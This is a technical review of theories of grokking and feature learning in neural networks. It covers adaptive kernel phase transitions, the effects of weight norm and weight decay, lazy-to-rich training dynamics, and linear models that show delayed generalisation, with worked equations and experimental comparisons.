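The first term comes from weight decay and is smallest at w = 0. The second lowers the action of any neuron whose output correlates with the remaining error, as measured by J. The square of J comes from averaging over the output weight v. A neuron with output weight v can reduce the loss in proportion to vJ, which multiplies its probability by e^(vJ). Averaging this factor over a Gaussian v with mean zero and variance σ_a²/N gives exp(σ_a²J²/2N). A neuron whose output correlates negatively with the error is just as useful, since its output weight can be negative.

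The remaining error in turn depends on the neurons, through the kernel

Q(x, x′) = σ_a² ⟨φ(w · x) φ(w · x′)⟩,

where the brackets denote the average over the distribution of w. The kernel measures how similar two inputs look to the hidden layer. It assigns to each component of the target a number q, its eigenvalue, and the network learns the fraction q/(q + σ²/n) of that component. So the weights determine the kernel, the kernel determines the remaining error, and the error determines the distribution of the weights. The theory looks for a solution in which all three agree, and its name, the adaptive kernel approach, refers to this adjustment of the kernel to the task.

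If N goes to infinity while everything else stays fixed, the second term of the action vanishes. The input weights then keep the distribution they had without data, and the kernel never changes. This fixed-kernel limit is the equilibrium counterpart of lazy training, and Rubin and colleagues use it as their baseline.

### Three phases

In both tasks, the action of a neuron depends on its weights mainly through the order parameter Φ, which measures how strongly the neuron has aligned with a feature of the target. The action is a function of Φ multiplied by the size of the input, so small differences in the function matter more when the input is large. Suppose the function is 0.1 higher at one minimum than at another. With an input size of 15, a neuron is 22% as likely to be at the higher minimum as at the lower one. With an input size of 150, the ratio is about one in three million. A smooth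 change in the action can therefore abruptly change which minimum most neurons occupy.

With little data or much noise, the lowest minimum lies at Φ = 0, and all neurons fluctuate around it. The fluctuations can grow along useful directions, so the network learns features to some extent, but gradually, and no group of neurons stands out.

With more data or less noise, new minima form away from zero. At first they are higher than the minimum at zero, so almost no neurons are there. At a critical setting, the new minima become as low as the one at zero, and some neurons are at the new minima while the others remain near zero. Rubin and colleagues call this the mixed phase. With still more data, the minimum at zero becomes higher than the new ones, and all neurons align with the feature.

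A mixed phase also occurs when a piston slowly compresses steam at 100 °C. The pressure rises until the first droplets form. Pushing the piston further then makes more droplets, with just enough steam condensing to keep the pressure constant. If all the steam condensed at once, the pressure would collapse and the water would evaporate again. The pressure rises again only once all the steam has condensed.

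Aligned neurons are the droplets in the network. The new minima are low only because the network still makes errors that an aligned neuron can correct. Each neuron that aligns reduces the remaining error and so raises the new minima slightly for all the others. If every neuron aligned at once, little error would be left, weight decay would dominate and the neurons would return to zero. So just enough neurons align to keep the new minima level with the minimum at zero, which is why the mixed phase extends over a range of settings.

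An earlier version of the theory, by Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel, approximated the distribution of a neuron's weights by a single bell curve, which cannot describe such a mixture. Rubin and colleagues use one bell curve for each minimum. They argue that this approximation becomes exact when the network's width, input size and dataset size grow together in suitable proportions and the output weights shrink.

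### A linear target with a cubic part

The first task has a target that depends on only one direction w* in a space of d inputs. With z = w* · x, the target is

y = z + ε(z³ − 3z), with ε = −0.3.

The inputs are random, so the cubic part in brackets is uncorrelated with z. The network's activation function is the error function, an S-shaped curve. The order parameter is the overlap Φ = w · w* between a neuron's weights and the hidden direction.

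Before the transition the remaining error also has just a linear and a cubic part, with coefficients b and c. For σ_w² = 0.5, the value in the experiments, the action simplifies to

S/d = Φ² − (u/π) s (b − cs)², with s = Φ²/(1 + Φ²).

Rubin and colleagues call u the effective interaction. It combines the settings of the experiment into one number:

u = n²σ_a²/(σ⁴dN).

For small Φ the neuron uses only the nearly straight middle of the S-curve, so it can correct only the linear error b. At larger Φ it also uses the ends, where the curve flattens, and this gives its output a negative cubic part. The target's cubic part is negative too, so c is negative and the term −cs adds to b. The benefit of alignment then grows faster than Φ² over a range of Φ, which creates new minima away from zero. For ε = −0.3, the new minima are near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1 when they become as deep as the one at zero, at u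 ≈ 30.2.

The main experiment used n = 3,000, d = 150, N = 700 and σ_a² = 8/N. With these numbers

u = 3,000² × (8/700) / (150 × 700 × σ⁴) ≈ 0.98/σ⁴,

and setting u = 30.2 gives σ² ≈ 0.18. At σ² = 0.3, u is only about 11. Data and noise enter the theory only as n/σ², so halving the noise has the same effect as doubling the number of examples. A wider network has a smaller u, so at otherwise fixed settings, adding neurons moves it away from the transition.

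To test this, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks on 50 random datasets for 360,000 passes through the data. They repeated the experiment at several sizes, from about 90 neurons and 375 examples up to 1,400 neurons and 6,000 examples. As the size grew, a sharp change developed around σ² = 0.18, below which the networks began to learn the cubic part. The distribution of Φ over the neurons also approached the predicted one, even for the rare neurons near Φ = 1.

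The match in the distribution is the stronger evidence, because it tests the whole curve. The location of the transition is less certain than the agreement at 0.18 suggests. The networks were trained at only five noise levels, so the experiment places the transition between 0.15 and 0.20 but no more precisely. Theory and experiment also differ visibly in the size of the learned cubic part near the transition, which Rubin and colleagues attribute to the finite size of the networks.

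Rubin and colleagues estimate that a network with a fixed kernel would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part of the target, whereas the trained networks began to learn it with 3,000. There are over half a million independent cubic functions of 150 inputs, and the fixed kernel gives them all the same small eigenvalue, so it cannot favour the one along w*. The trained networks learn the direction w* from the easier linear part, and neurons aligned with it can then represent the cubic part as well. Rubin and colleagues call this assisted learning. They conjecture that the required data grow in proportion to d, compared with d³ for the fixed kernel, but their derivation shows this only for the ratio n/σ².

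### Modular addition

The second task is addition modulo a prime p, in the set-up of *Grokking modular arithmetic*, with a network that squares its hidden values. The training set contains all p² pairs, which makes the problem highly symmetric. Adding a constant to one of the two numbers only shifts the answers, and multiplying both numbers and the answer by the same factor turns one frequency into another. The kernel must therefore treat all p − 1 non-zero frequencies alike, and the network learns them to the same degree, so a single number a, the fraction of the target not yet learned, describes the whole remaining error.

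A neuron's weights for the first number form a list of p values, which one can write as a sum of waves, and the same holds for the second number. For a given frequency, let Φ be the squared amplitude of the wave. At the minima it is the same for both numbers, and the action for this frequency becomes

S/p = Φ − ua²Φ² + γΦ³/3, with u = 2σ_a²p²/(Nσ⁴).

The first term is ordinary weight decay. The second is the gain from correcting the remaining error, and it is proportional to Φ² because a neuron needs waves for both numbers to carry information about their sum. On its own, this term would make the action fall without limit at large Φ. Rubin and colleagues therefore added the last term, an extra penalty of strength γ on the sixth power of the wave amplitudes.

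The formula shows why the change must be a jump. Close to Φ = 0 the first term is much larger than the others, so the action always rises from zero with a slope of 1, however large u becomes. The minimum at zero cannot slide outwards, as it would in a continuous transition. A neuron can leave it only for a separate minimum at a distance. The two are level when S = 0 at the second minimum as well. Dividing the action by Φ, this means that

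1 − ua²Φ + γΦ²/3 = 0

must have a double root, which requires ua² = √(4γ/3). The second minimum then lies at Φ = √(3/γ).

The published example uses p = 401, N = 1,000, σ_a² = 0.002/N and γ = 0.0001, which gives u ≈ 0.000643/σ⁴. The two minima are equally deep when ua² ≈ 0.0115, with the second at Φ ≈ 173. Before the transition the network has learned almost nothing, so a = 1 and the threshold is at σ² ≈ 0.236.

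The same equations describe the mixed phase. The fraction not learned is a = σ²/(σ² + q), where the eigenvalue q is the share of aligned neurons multiplied by σ_a²Φ² ≈ 0.06. So ua², which has the role of the pressure in the steam example, is approximately 0.000643/(σ² + q)². The minima stay level only if σ² + q stays at 0.236, so q must rise by exactly as much as σ² falls. Each reduction of σ² by 0.006 therefore aligns another tenth of the neurons, until all of them are aligned at σ² ≈ 0.176.

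| Noise σ² | ua² | Minima of the action | Aligned neurons | Not learned, a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.0071 | only Φ = 0 | none | 1 |
| 0.245 | 0.0107 | a second at Φ ≈ 146, but higher | practically none | 1 |
| 0.236 | 0.0115 | level, at 0 and 173 | first few | 1 |
| 0.206 | 0.0115 | level | half | 0.87 |
| 0.176 | 0.0115 | level | all | 0.75 |
| 0.150 | 0.0124 | the second, at Φ ≈ 197, is lower | all | 0.66 |

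The values in the table come from working through the equations by hand and are not published figures. Rubin and colleagues solved the equation for *a* numerically and place the mixed phase between σ² ≈ 0.227 and σ² ≈ 0.175, with *a* falling from 1 to 0.7. The two calculations agree on the lower end, but the double-root condition used here puts the start at 0.236 and the fall in error at about 25%, compared with 30% in the paper. It is unclear why they differ. Both calculations give the same order of events.

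The error falls by only 25 or 30% in the phase transition that is supposed to explain grokking, but the effect on accuracy would be larger. The network's average output is the target multiplied by 1 − a, so even at a = 0.7 the correct answer has the highest average score for every pair.

The comparison with real networks is weaker here than for the cubic target, because Rubin and colleagues trained no networks on modular addition. They point out that the aligned neurons have the cosine-shaped weights known from *Grokking modular arithmetic*. But their penalty keeps the frequencies independent, so a neuron can have several, and in the last phase would have all of them, whereas each neuron in the earlier paper's explicit solution has only one. The penalty therefore probably affects which solution the theory predicts. Rubin and colleagues found qualitatively similar results with a more natural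 penalty on the weights themselves, though only by making a further approximation.

The fixed-kernel limit does poorly on this task as well. Before the transition, the kernel treats alike all (p − 1)² pairs of a frequency for the first number and a frequency for the second, while the target uses only the p − 1 pairs with equal frequencies. Such a kernel needs on the order of p² examples to learn the target, which is essentially the whole table. *Why Do You Grok?* reached the same conclusion for lazy training.

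### Later versions of the theory

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), two of whom worked on the original paper, take a simpler approach to the data requirement in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*. They start from the probability that a random network, drawn from the distribution without data, already matches the target. The smaller this probability, the more examples training needs, roughly in proportion to its negative logarithm. They then compare the ways a random network could match the target and look for the most probable one.

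For a cubic target, suppose that M of the N neurons align with the hidden direction. Each alignment adds about d to the negative logarithm, for a total of Md. The aligned neurons must also produce the whole output, which requires unusually large output weights and adds about N/M. The sum Md + N/M is smallest at M = √(N/d), where it is of order √(Nd). If the width grows in proportion to d, so does the data requirement. Without aligned neurons, the requirement would be of order d³. In experiments, as predicted, the number of examples at which networks began to learn the target grew in proportion to d, and the number of aligned neurons in proportion to √(N/d). This supports the 2023 conjecture by a different argument, though one that gives only proportions and no exact thresholds.

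The same method covers networks with three layers and attention, the component of transformers that relates different positions of the input. In three-layer networks, it correctly predicted that widening the first layer would move the aligned neurons from the first layer to the second.

The result also changes how many neurons align in the mixed phase. In the 2023 theory, a fixed share of the neurons aligns, however large the network. With the more usual scaling of the output weights in the 2025 paper, √(N/d) neurons align. This share shrinks as the network grows, so the droplets can be very few. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, saw this in a network with 512 hidden neurons trained on sparse parity with four relevant bits out of 35. The network abruptly began to learn above a critical number of examples, with only nine of its neurons strongly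 correlated with the target.

Göring and colleagues also found a weakness in the mean-field approximation. Their version, which builds on that of Rubin and colleagues, predicted roughly when learning would begin, but afterwards the test error of real networks fell much faster than predicted. They attribute this to competition between neurons. A neuron that happens to be slightly better aligned receives larger updates and aligns further, which reduces the remaining error for the others, and they then shrink under weight decay. A theory in which every neuron follows the same average distribution largely leaves this out. When they allowed the typical weight size to adjust separately for each input, the theory matched the learning curves closely.

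Whether a two-layer network has a first-order transition, a jump between two stable states, depends on its activation and target. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) supports such a transition in networks with few neurons and the error function as activation. As the data increase, a state with specialised neurons first appears as a less favoured alternative and only later becomes the equilibrium. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) reports that in a model with a single feature, the transition is continuous for the activation |x| and absent for ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In the theory of Göring and colleagues, learning starts when the unaligned state becomes unstable, whereas in that of Rubin and colleagues, this state remains a local minimum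 but is no longer the lowest.

*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also objects to comparing adaptive-kernel theories only with the fixed kernel. A much simpler theory, which essentially rescales the kernel without favouring particular directions, already accounts for most of the difference between finite and infinitely wide networks, including some with ten hidden layers. However, Ringel and colleagues explain that rescaling is not enough for the cubic target, because a rescaled kernel still treats all cubic functions alike and so still needs about d³ examples. The cubic experiment is therefore good evidence that the features themselves change.

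### Unseen examples and training time

Neither of the two transitions worked out so far involves a network that has memorised its training set. For the cubic target, the calculation replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes any difference between training error and test error. For modular addition, there are no unseen pairs. In both cases, the equations describe a change from a network that has not learned the target feature to one that has.

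Rubin and colleagues therefore ran a separate check with a small training set of n = 600 examples. They set d = 150, with a stronger cubic part (ε = −1.2) and low noise (σ² = 0.05), and trained an ensemble of 50 networks for seven million passes through the data. To drive the transition, they reduced the width from 2,800 to 1,400 and then to 700 neurons, which raises u from about 3.8 to 15.

At a width of 2,800, the distribution of Φ had only the minimum at zero. The narrower networks had two more minima, which deepened as the width fell. With 700 neurons, the test loss stayed flat or rose slightly for a long time and then dropped sharply. The narrower networks also kept learning the cubic part on test data after progress on the training data had slowed. So delayed generalisation occurs in networks that show signs of the transition. But three widths are too few to establish a jump, and Rubin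 and colleagues did not calculate where the transition should lie for this training set.

The theory also does not predict how long the delay lasts, and Ringel and colleagues themselves list grokking among the phenomena that require a theory of training dynamics.

The action gives a hint of how long the transition could take. In the modular addition example, a neuron must cross a barrier to move from Φ = 0 to the second minimum. At the transition, the action at the top of this barrier is about 26p, or roughly 10,000 for p = 401, and the chance of finding a neuron there is of the order of e^(−10,000). Random noise alone would practically never move a neuron across, even once the second minimum has become more probable. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the delay in grokking to this kind of trapping, in cases where the barriers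 are low enough to cross. With p = 401, a network that starts with small weights would stay in the unaligned state for any realistic training time, so the equilibrium calculation would predict the wrong final state.

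## Derivation from training dynamics: weight decay, fixed features and learned features

The equilibrium theory does not include training time, so it cannot predict how long a plateau lasts. Weight decay sets a natural time scale. With learning rate η and weight decay coefficient λ, a weight that the loss no longer affects shrinks by a factor of e in about 1/(ηλ) steps. One experiment below uses η = 0.002 and λ = 0.0001, which gives five million steps. Several theories derive the delay from this slow shrinking, but they differ on why it makes a network generalise.

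### The size of the weights

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark describe a network by its weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. For each norm, they trained the network to minimise the training loss, rescaling the weights to that norm after every step, and then recorded the training and test losses. Plotted against the norm, the training loss is L-shaped, high for small norms and close to zero from a certain norm upwards. The test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum near a particular norm. Above that norm, many settings of the weights fit the training examples, but the ones that training finds generalise badly.

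A network with a large initial norm quickly fits the training data with weights close to their initial values. After that, only weight decay changes the weights, and the norm shrinks to the value at the bottom of the U-shaped test loss curve in a time inversely proportional to the weight decay strength λ. A network with a small initial norm doesn't need this reduction.

The researchers tested this on a small network trained to reproduce the outputs of another network of the same design from 100 examples. When they doubled the usual initial weights, the network never generalised without weight decay. It generalised late with a weight decay of λ = 0.03 and much sooner with λ = 1. When they halved the initial weights, it generalised quickly at every setting. A finer sweep with the doubled weights showed that the time to fit the training set did not depend on λ, while the time to generalise was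 proportional to 1/λ.

Training on few examples with large initial weights also produced grokking outside algorithmic tasks. For handwritten digits, *Omnigrok* used 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. For film reviews, a recurrent network with six times the usual initial weights fitted 1,000 reviews within 100 steps, but its test accuracy started to rise only after about 1,000 steps. For predicting a molecular property, a network with three times the usual initial weights and 200 examples showed a sharp drop in test loss after about 10,000 steps. The molecule runs had no weight decay, so the explanation for them has to rely on some implicit regularisation that the paper does not identify.

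Networks can grok algorithmic tasks without enlarged initial weights. *Omnigrok* attributes this to the embeddings. With regular embeddings, the decoder for addition only has to distinguish on the order of p cases, whereas with random embeddings it has to store on the order of p² pairs, which takes larger weights. An ordinary initial weight norm is therefore already too large for regular embeddings. In a transformer learning addition modulo 113, the norm rose during memorisation and fell below its initial value as the network generalised. When the researchers reduced the initial norm to 0.8 times its usual value and held it there throughout training, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

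That last experiment is good evidence that the norm affects the delay, but it does not show that the norm itself determines which solutions generalise. For many networks, the norm cannot determine this. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) points out that many common networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all weights by a positive constant c multiplies every output by c^L for a fixed number L. The order of the outputs stays the same, so the network gives the same answers, and every classifier that exists at one norm also exists at all the others. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also accepts that norm and grokking are correlated but considers the causal relationship unclear.

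### Grokking while the norm rises

In homogeneous networks, then, the norm must matter through its effect on training. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that large initial weights delay generalisation because they make training lazy. Anything else that makes training lazy should then have the same effect. To test this, they kept the initial weights the same and multiplied the network's output by a constant κ. When κ is large, a tiny change in the weights moves the output to its target, so the features barely change, whereas a small κ requires the weights to move far, which changes the features from the start.

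Their main example is small enough to analyse. The target depends on one direction β in a space of D random inputs, y = ½(β · x)², and the network is

f(x) = (κ/N) Σ [wᵢ · x + (ε/2)(wᵢ · x)²].

The initial NTK has an eigenvalue of 1/D for linear functions of the input but only about 2ε²/D² for nearly all quadratic ones. A lazy network therefore fits its training examples largely with linear functions, although the target has no linear part, and it would need on the order of D² examples to learn the target. A network that learns features can learn it from on the order of D examples. Kumar and colleagues expected grokking when the number of training examples is between these two values, provided that the features change late.

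This can be followed inside the network because its output depends on the weights only through two averages. The mean weight vector w̄ produces the linear part of the output, and M, the average of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ, produces the quadratic part. Perfect generalisation requires w̄ = 0 and M = ββᵀ/(κε). During training the linear part first grew, which raised the test loss while the training loss fell. Later the linear part shrank, M aligned with β, and the test loss dropped. With 50 training examples the network never generalised, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 it generalised without delay.

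In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues varied how well the initial features suited the task by replacing the labels with eigenvectors of the initial NTK on random data. With the leading eigenvector as the target, the test loss fell together with the training loss. With the 70th, the test loss fell late, and with the 100th it did not fall at all. Poor initial features thus delay generalisation only if there is enough data to learn better ones.

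These networks used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and in the main example their weight norm increased as they grokked. The norm also increased in a two-layer network that grokked addition modulo 23 after training on 90% of the pairs. Grokking therefore does not require a falling norm. Changing κ alone, with the same initial weights, could also remove the delay on handwritten digits and in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. The large initial norm in *Omnigrok* therefore seems to be one of several ways to start training in the lazy regime.

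In this account, weight decay instead tends to push the network out of the lazy regime. Lazy training requires the weights to move only in certain coordinated ways, but weight decay shrinks them all regardless. In one set of runs, raising λ from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising κ from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back.

Kumar and colleagues give no formula for how long the lazy stage lasts. The transformer is also a problem for their account, because its loss departed from that of the linearised model early in training, yet it still grokked later. They conclude that a change from lazy to rich training is sufficient for grokking but not necessary.

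### When the lazy stage ends

Lyu and colleagues derive the missing time for homogeneous networks with large initial weights and weak weight decay. Let the network start at αθ₀, where θ₀ is a fixed setting at which the output is zero and α is large. While the network is lazy, weight decay shrinks the weights but hardly changes their direction, so after time t they are close to αe^(−λt)θ₀. By homogeneity the output contains the factor

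(αe^(−λt))^L.

As long as this factor is large, a very small change in direction produces all the output that the training examples require. The network can therefore stay lazy while its norm falls by a large amount, whereas the usual theory of lazy training assumes that the weights barely move. The factor reaches 1 at

t = (1/λ) ln α.

After that, small changes of direction are no longer enough, and the features have to change. Each training step advances t by η, so the switch comes about (1/(ηλ)) ln α steps into training.

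The theorem also explains why the change is abrupt, since the transition becomes arbitrarily short relative to the plateau as α grows. For any small positive c and large enough α, the network still gives the lazy solution at (1 − c) times the switching time. By (1 + c) times the switching time, its weights are close to ones that satisfy the first-order conditions for fitting the data with the smallest norm (for classification, with the largest margin).

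One example is a 97 × 97 multiplication table, with the model trained on 5% of the entries. The model stores the table as UUᵀ − VVᵀ, where U and V are trainable matrices. In the lazy stage it learns each entry separately and sets all unseen entries to zero. A small norm favours tables of low rank, and a multiplication table has rank 1, so the late solution can fill in the missing entries. With α = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the formula predicts the switch at about 230,000 steps. In the experiment the model fitted the training entries after about ten steps, and its test loss fell after about a million. The prediction is too early by a factor of about four, though the proof assumes the limit of large α, and 10 is not very large.

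Two-layer networks on modular addition behaved similarly. With p = 97, 40% of the pairs used for training, η = 0.002 and λ = 0.0001, they reached full training accuracy within a million steps and full test accuracy within about ten million. Larger initial weights or weaker decay delayed the jump in test accuracy. Without weight decay, the networks still generalised eventually, but gradually.

The switch can also make a network worse. Lyu and colleagues trained a model whose lazy solution separates two classes by the widest ordinary margin, while its late solution tends to use few inputs. When only three of 100,000 inputs mattered, training on 256 examples produced grokking. On data generated to have a wide ordinary margin, test accuracy was 100% early on and later dropped to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking". The formula therefore predicts when the solution changes, but whether the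 new solution is better depends on the task.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, object that the theorem does not prove grokking. Weights that satisfy the first-order conditions need not have the smallest norm, and the theorem does not guarantee that they generalise. The proof also assumes smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU networks in the modular addition experiment.

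### The error that weight decay leaves behind

A network that has memorised its training set gets every training example right, so it is unclear why its features keep changing. Pracher and colleagues argue that weight decay prevents the network from fitting the data exactly, and that the small remaining error slowly changes the features.

They consider networks trained on the squared error, with the loss

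(c/2)|r|² + (λ/2)|θ|².

Here r is the list of remaining errors, output minus target, for all training examples, and c is a constant that comes from averaging. To remove c from the equations, let each training step advance time by cη and write μ = λ/c. For small steps, the weights then follow

dθ/dt = −Jᵀr − μθ,

where J contains the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights. The NTK is K = JJᵀ, so multiplying by J gives the change in the errors:

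dr/dt = −Kr − μJθ.

In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, doubling all the weights multiplies the outputs f by four. For such a network Jθ = 2f, and f is the target y plus the error r. This gives

dr/dt = −(K + 2μ)r − 2μy.

If the NTK stays fixed, the errors settle at a value other than zero. In a direction where the NTK has eigenvalue Λ, the remaining error is

r = −2μy/(Λ + 2μ).

The network misses 1% of that component of the target when Λ = 198μ, 10% when Λ = 18μ, and half when Λ = 2μ. It misses the largest fractions in the directions that its current features represent worst. Training accuracy can still be 100%, because the correct answer only needs to have the highest score.

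Pracher and colleagues then let the NTK change. They follow a single direction, one of the waves that make up the modular addition table, and define Λ as the strength of the NTK in that direction. The two coupled equations are

dr/dt = −(Λ + 2μ)r − 2μy,

dΛ/dt = −ar − 2μΛ.

The constant a measures how strongly the error changes the NTK. If y is positive, the output falls short of the target, so r is negative, and for positive a the term −ar strengthens the NTK. A stronger NTK reduces the error, which slows the NTK's further growth, while weight decay weakens the NTK at the rate 2μ.

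After memorisation the error adjusts quickly to the current Λ. Inserting its settled value into the second equation leaves

dΛ/dt = 2μ[ay/(Λ + 2μ) − Λ].

Weight decay multiplies both terms. It weakens the NTK directly but also creates the error that strengthens the NTK, so a smaller λ slows both growth and shrinkage. The time scale is 1/μ, which corresponds to 1/(ηλ) training steps.

The theory assumes that the network generalises when Λ reaches a threshold Λ_g. Each unseen pair switches to the right answer at its own value of Λ, and if these values lie close together, accuracy jumps although Λ grows smoothly. For weak decay one can solve the equation by hand. The quantity Λ² approaches ay exponentially, and starting from Λ₀ it reaches the threshold after

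s = (1/(4ηλ)) ln[(ay − Λ₀²)/(ay − Λ_g²)]

steps, counted from the end of memorisation. A better initial NTK (a larger Λ₀) shortens the delay.

The theory also sets upper limits on weight decay. Growth stops at Λ = √(μ² + ay) − μ, which falls as μ increases. The network can reach the threshold only if

μ < (ay − Λ_g²)/(2Λ_g).

As μ approaches this limit, the delay grows logarithmically, and beyond it the features never become strong enough. Strong decay can also prevent memorisation. For instance, the network can reproduce 90% of a component of the target only if μ ≤ Λ/18 in that direction. Each learning rate must also be small enough for training to remain stable.

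### Two grids of networks

Pracher and colleagues tested the dependence on η and λ by training one network for each combination of values on a grid. The task was addition modulo 23, and the training set contained 368 of the 529 ordered pairs.

| | Two-layer network | One-block transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 84 × 90 (7,560 networks) | 42 × 45 (1,890 networks) |
| Steps per run | 24,000 | 60,000 |
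| Learning rates η | 0.1 to 100 | 0.005 to 1,000 |
| Weight decay λ | 0.000005 to 0.002 | 0.0000001 to 0.001 |
| ηλ at the boundary between memorising and grokking | 0.00011 | 0.000017 |
| The same, multiplied by the steps per run | 2.6 | 1.0 |

When ηλ was small, the networks only memorised within the step limit. Larger values led to grokking, but still stronger decay or very high learning rates prevented the networks from fitting the training set or made them forget it. Over a wide range of weak decay, the boundary between memorising and grokking roughly followed a curve of constant ηλ. The last row of the table comes from the fitted boundaries, which imply that a network grokked if its run lasted longer than about 2.6/(ηλ) steps, or 1.0/(ηλ) for the transformer.

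The grokking times within the region agree with this. Pracher and colleagues counted the steps from the start of training until test accuracy reached 10% for the two-layer networks and 80% for the transformers. Both times were proportional to 1/(ηλ), with a median of 0.92/(ηλ) for the transformers. The scaling was derived for homogeneous networks, but it also held for the transformers, which are not homogeneous.

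The grids are much weaker evidence about the growth of the NTK. To match the boundary for two-layer networks, the researchers fitted Λ₀, Λ_g and the product ay, plus a factor that multiplies all predicted times. The fitted factor is about 25, and the fitted threshold is only 0.03% higher than the starting value. These numbers are hard to interpret as a feature growing from weak to strong, and the paper treats them as effective parameters that do not measure the NTK. The upper limit on weight decay for grokking, λ = 0.0007, comes from the same fit, and the researchers placed the limit for memorisation, about 0.00084, where it best separated the observed outcomes. The fitted curve also matches the shape of the boundary only approximately, since at weak decay the observed boundary follows λ to the power −1.17 and the fitted curve follows λ to the power −0.90. Within each grid, all the networks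 shared one random seed and one training set, so the experiment does not show how much the delay varies between seeds.

The derivation depends on several assumptions. The network must be homogeneous, which rules out biases, layer normalisation and standard attention. A single wave must evolve without mixing with the others. To reduce mixing, the researchers chose a training set with the same symmetry as the task: whenever it contains a pair (a, b), it also contains every pair with the same difference. The coupling constant must be positive and change little, but homogeneity and the symmetry of the task do not guarantee either condition. The theory also needs weight decay. With μ = 0, the error falls to zero and the NTK stops changing, so no slow stage of this kind follows memorisation. The networks that Kumar and colleagues trained without weight decay must therefore have grokked by another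 mechanism.

### Grokking with fixed features

A linear model can produce the same time scale without learning any features. In the model f(x) = θ · φ(x), φ(x) is a fixed list of features and training changes only the weights θ, so the NTK, φ(x) · φ(x′), is constant. In the simplest case that Xu and colleagues treat, the correct output is zero for every input and the weights start at random values.

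If there are more features than training examples, some directions in the space of weights are perpendicular to the features of every training example. The weights in such a direction have no effect on the training error, so the gradient of the error does not change them. Only weight decay does. If θ_v is the component of the weights in this direction, then after s steps

θ_v(s) = (1 − ηλ)^s θ_v(0) ≈ e^(−ηλs) θ_v(0).

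The features of an unseen example usually do have a part in this direction, which adds an error proportional to θ_v². This test error falls from E₀ to E in

s = ln(E₀/E)/(2ηλ)

steps. In a direction that the training examples cover, with strength ν, each step multiplies the weights by 1 − η(ν + λ), which is much faster. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.001 and ν = 1, the training error falls by a factor of 100 in about 22 steps, and the test error takes about 23,000. The model groks because its random initial weights take that long to fade. If they had been zero, there would have been nothing to forget.

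When the target is not zero, weight decay still drives the uncovered components to zero, which is the wrong value for some of them, so the model generalises only if the training examples cover the target well enough. Xu and colleagues prove that, for any target the features can represent, and with enough examples and features, gradient descent with weight decay fits the training data early, generalises badly for a long time and finally reaches a small test error. A small enough λ makes the delay arbitrarily long. In their experiments, the delay in non-linear networks depended on the training settings in qualitatively the same way.

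The formulas from the linear model and the spectral theory both divide a logarithm by a multiple of ηλ, as does the switching time in Lyu's theorem once it is converted into steps. They share this form largely because, after memorisation, the error gradient is almost zero in all these models, and ηλ is the main rate left in the update. Xu and colleagues cite work by Notsawo and colleagues that finds the same time scale for a general loss with an added penalty. A grokking time proportional to 1/(ηλ) is therefore good evidence that weight decay controls the delay, but, as Pracher and colleagues explicitly concede, it does not show whether the features changed.

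Other models with fixed features grok without weight decay, and their delays depend on something else. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, solved a linear model that learns from random inputs with targets produced by another linear model. The decisive quantity is ρ, the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. For ρ < 1, the test accuracy follows the training accuracy after

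ln[1/(1 − √ρ)] / [2η(1 − √ρ)²]

steps. With η = 0.01 this gives about 40 steps at ρ = 0.1 but about 56,000 at ρ = 0.9. Near ρ = 1 the training examples barely cover some directions, so gradient descent learns those very slowly. Above 1 some directions are not covered at all, and without weight decay their error remains for good.

Levi and colleagues also show that accuracy can jump without any sudden change in the model. They count an answer as correct when its squared error is below a chosen limit. The test loss falls smoothly, but by their formula accuracy is 8% when the loss is 100 times the limit and 95% when it is a quarter of the limit, so the jump results from the choice of limit. This applies to regression tasks scored in this way. Modular addition is scored differently, by whether the model picks the right one of p answers, but accuracy can also jump there while the model improves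 gradually.

For classification, *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) finds long delays in a linear model when the training data are close to the threshold at which a plane can separate the two classes, again without regularisation. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) finds a delay even when the classes are well separated. In its model, the direction of the dividing plane and its offset from the origin change at different speeds. The examples closest to the plane control the offset late in training, and the effective step size for the offset shrinks in proportion to 1/t. An early error in the offset can therefore persist long after the model classifies all the training examples correctly.

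The Gaussian processes of Miller and colleagues are a less clear case. They have no hidden layers, but training adjusts the kernel's amplitude and length scale, the latter of which determines how close two inputs must be to count as similar. The kernel therefore changes, though in a far simpler way than in a network. Removing the complexity penalty eliminated grokking in these experiments, and removing weight decay eliminated it in Miller and colleagues' linear regression.

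### Evidence that the features matter

Fixed features can explain a delay, but they have trouble explaining why a network generalises at all on modular addition. *Why Do You Grok?* showed that, for large p, a lazy network needs a far larger share of the addition table than one that learns features. If there are too few training pairs for the lazy solution, the network would still fail on unseen pairs after its initial weights faded. The quadratic example of Kumar and colleagues shows the same limit, since the delay lengthens and the final test loss gets worse as κ grows and the features become fixed.

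Pracher and colleagues found that the wave-like structure in their network's NTK kept developing after memorisation, which cannot happen in a fixed-feature model because its NTK does not change. They also tested whether this structure affects the delay. First they trained a deeper network on addition modulo 97 and used its NTK to compute a table of how similarly it treats each pair of the 97 answers. Then they trained 40 pairs of networks with a single hidden layer. The two networks in a pair had the same initial weights and training set, but during the first 3,000 steps one of them received an extra penalty if its own similarity table differed from the deeper network's. After that, both trained in the same way.

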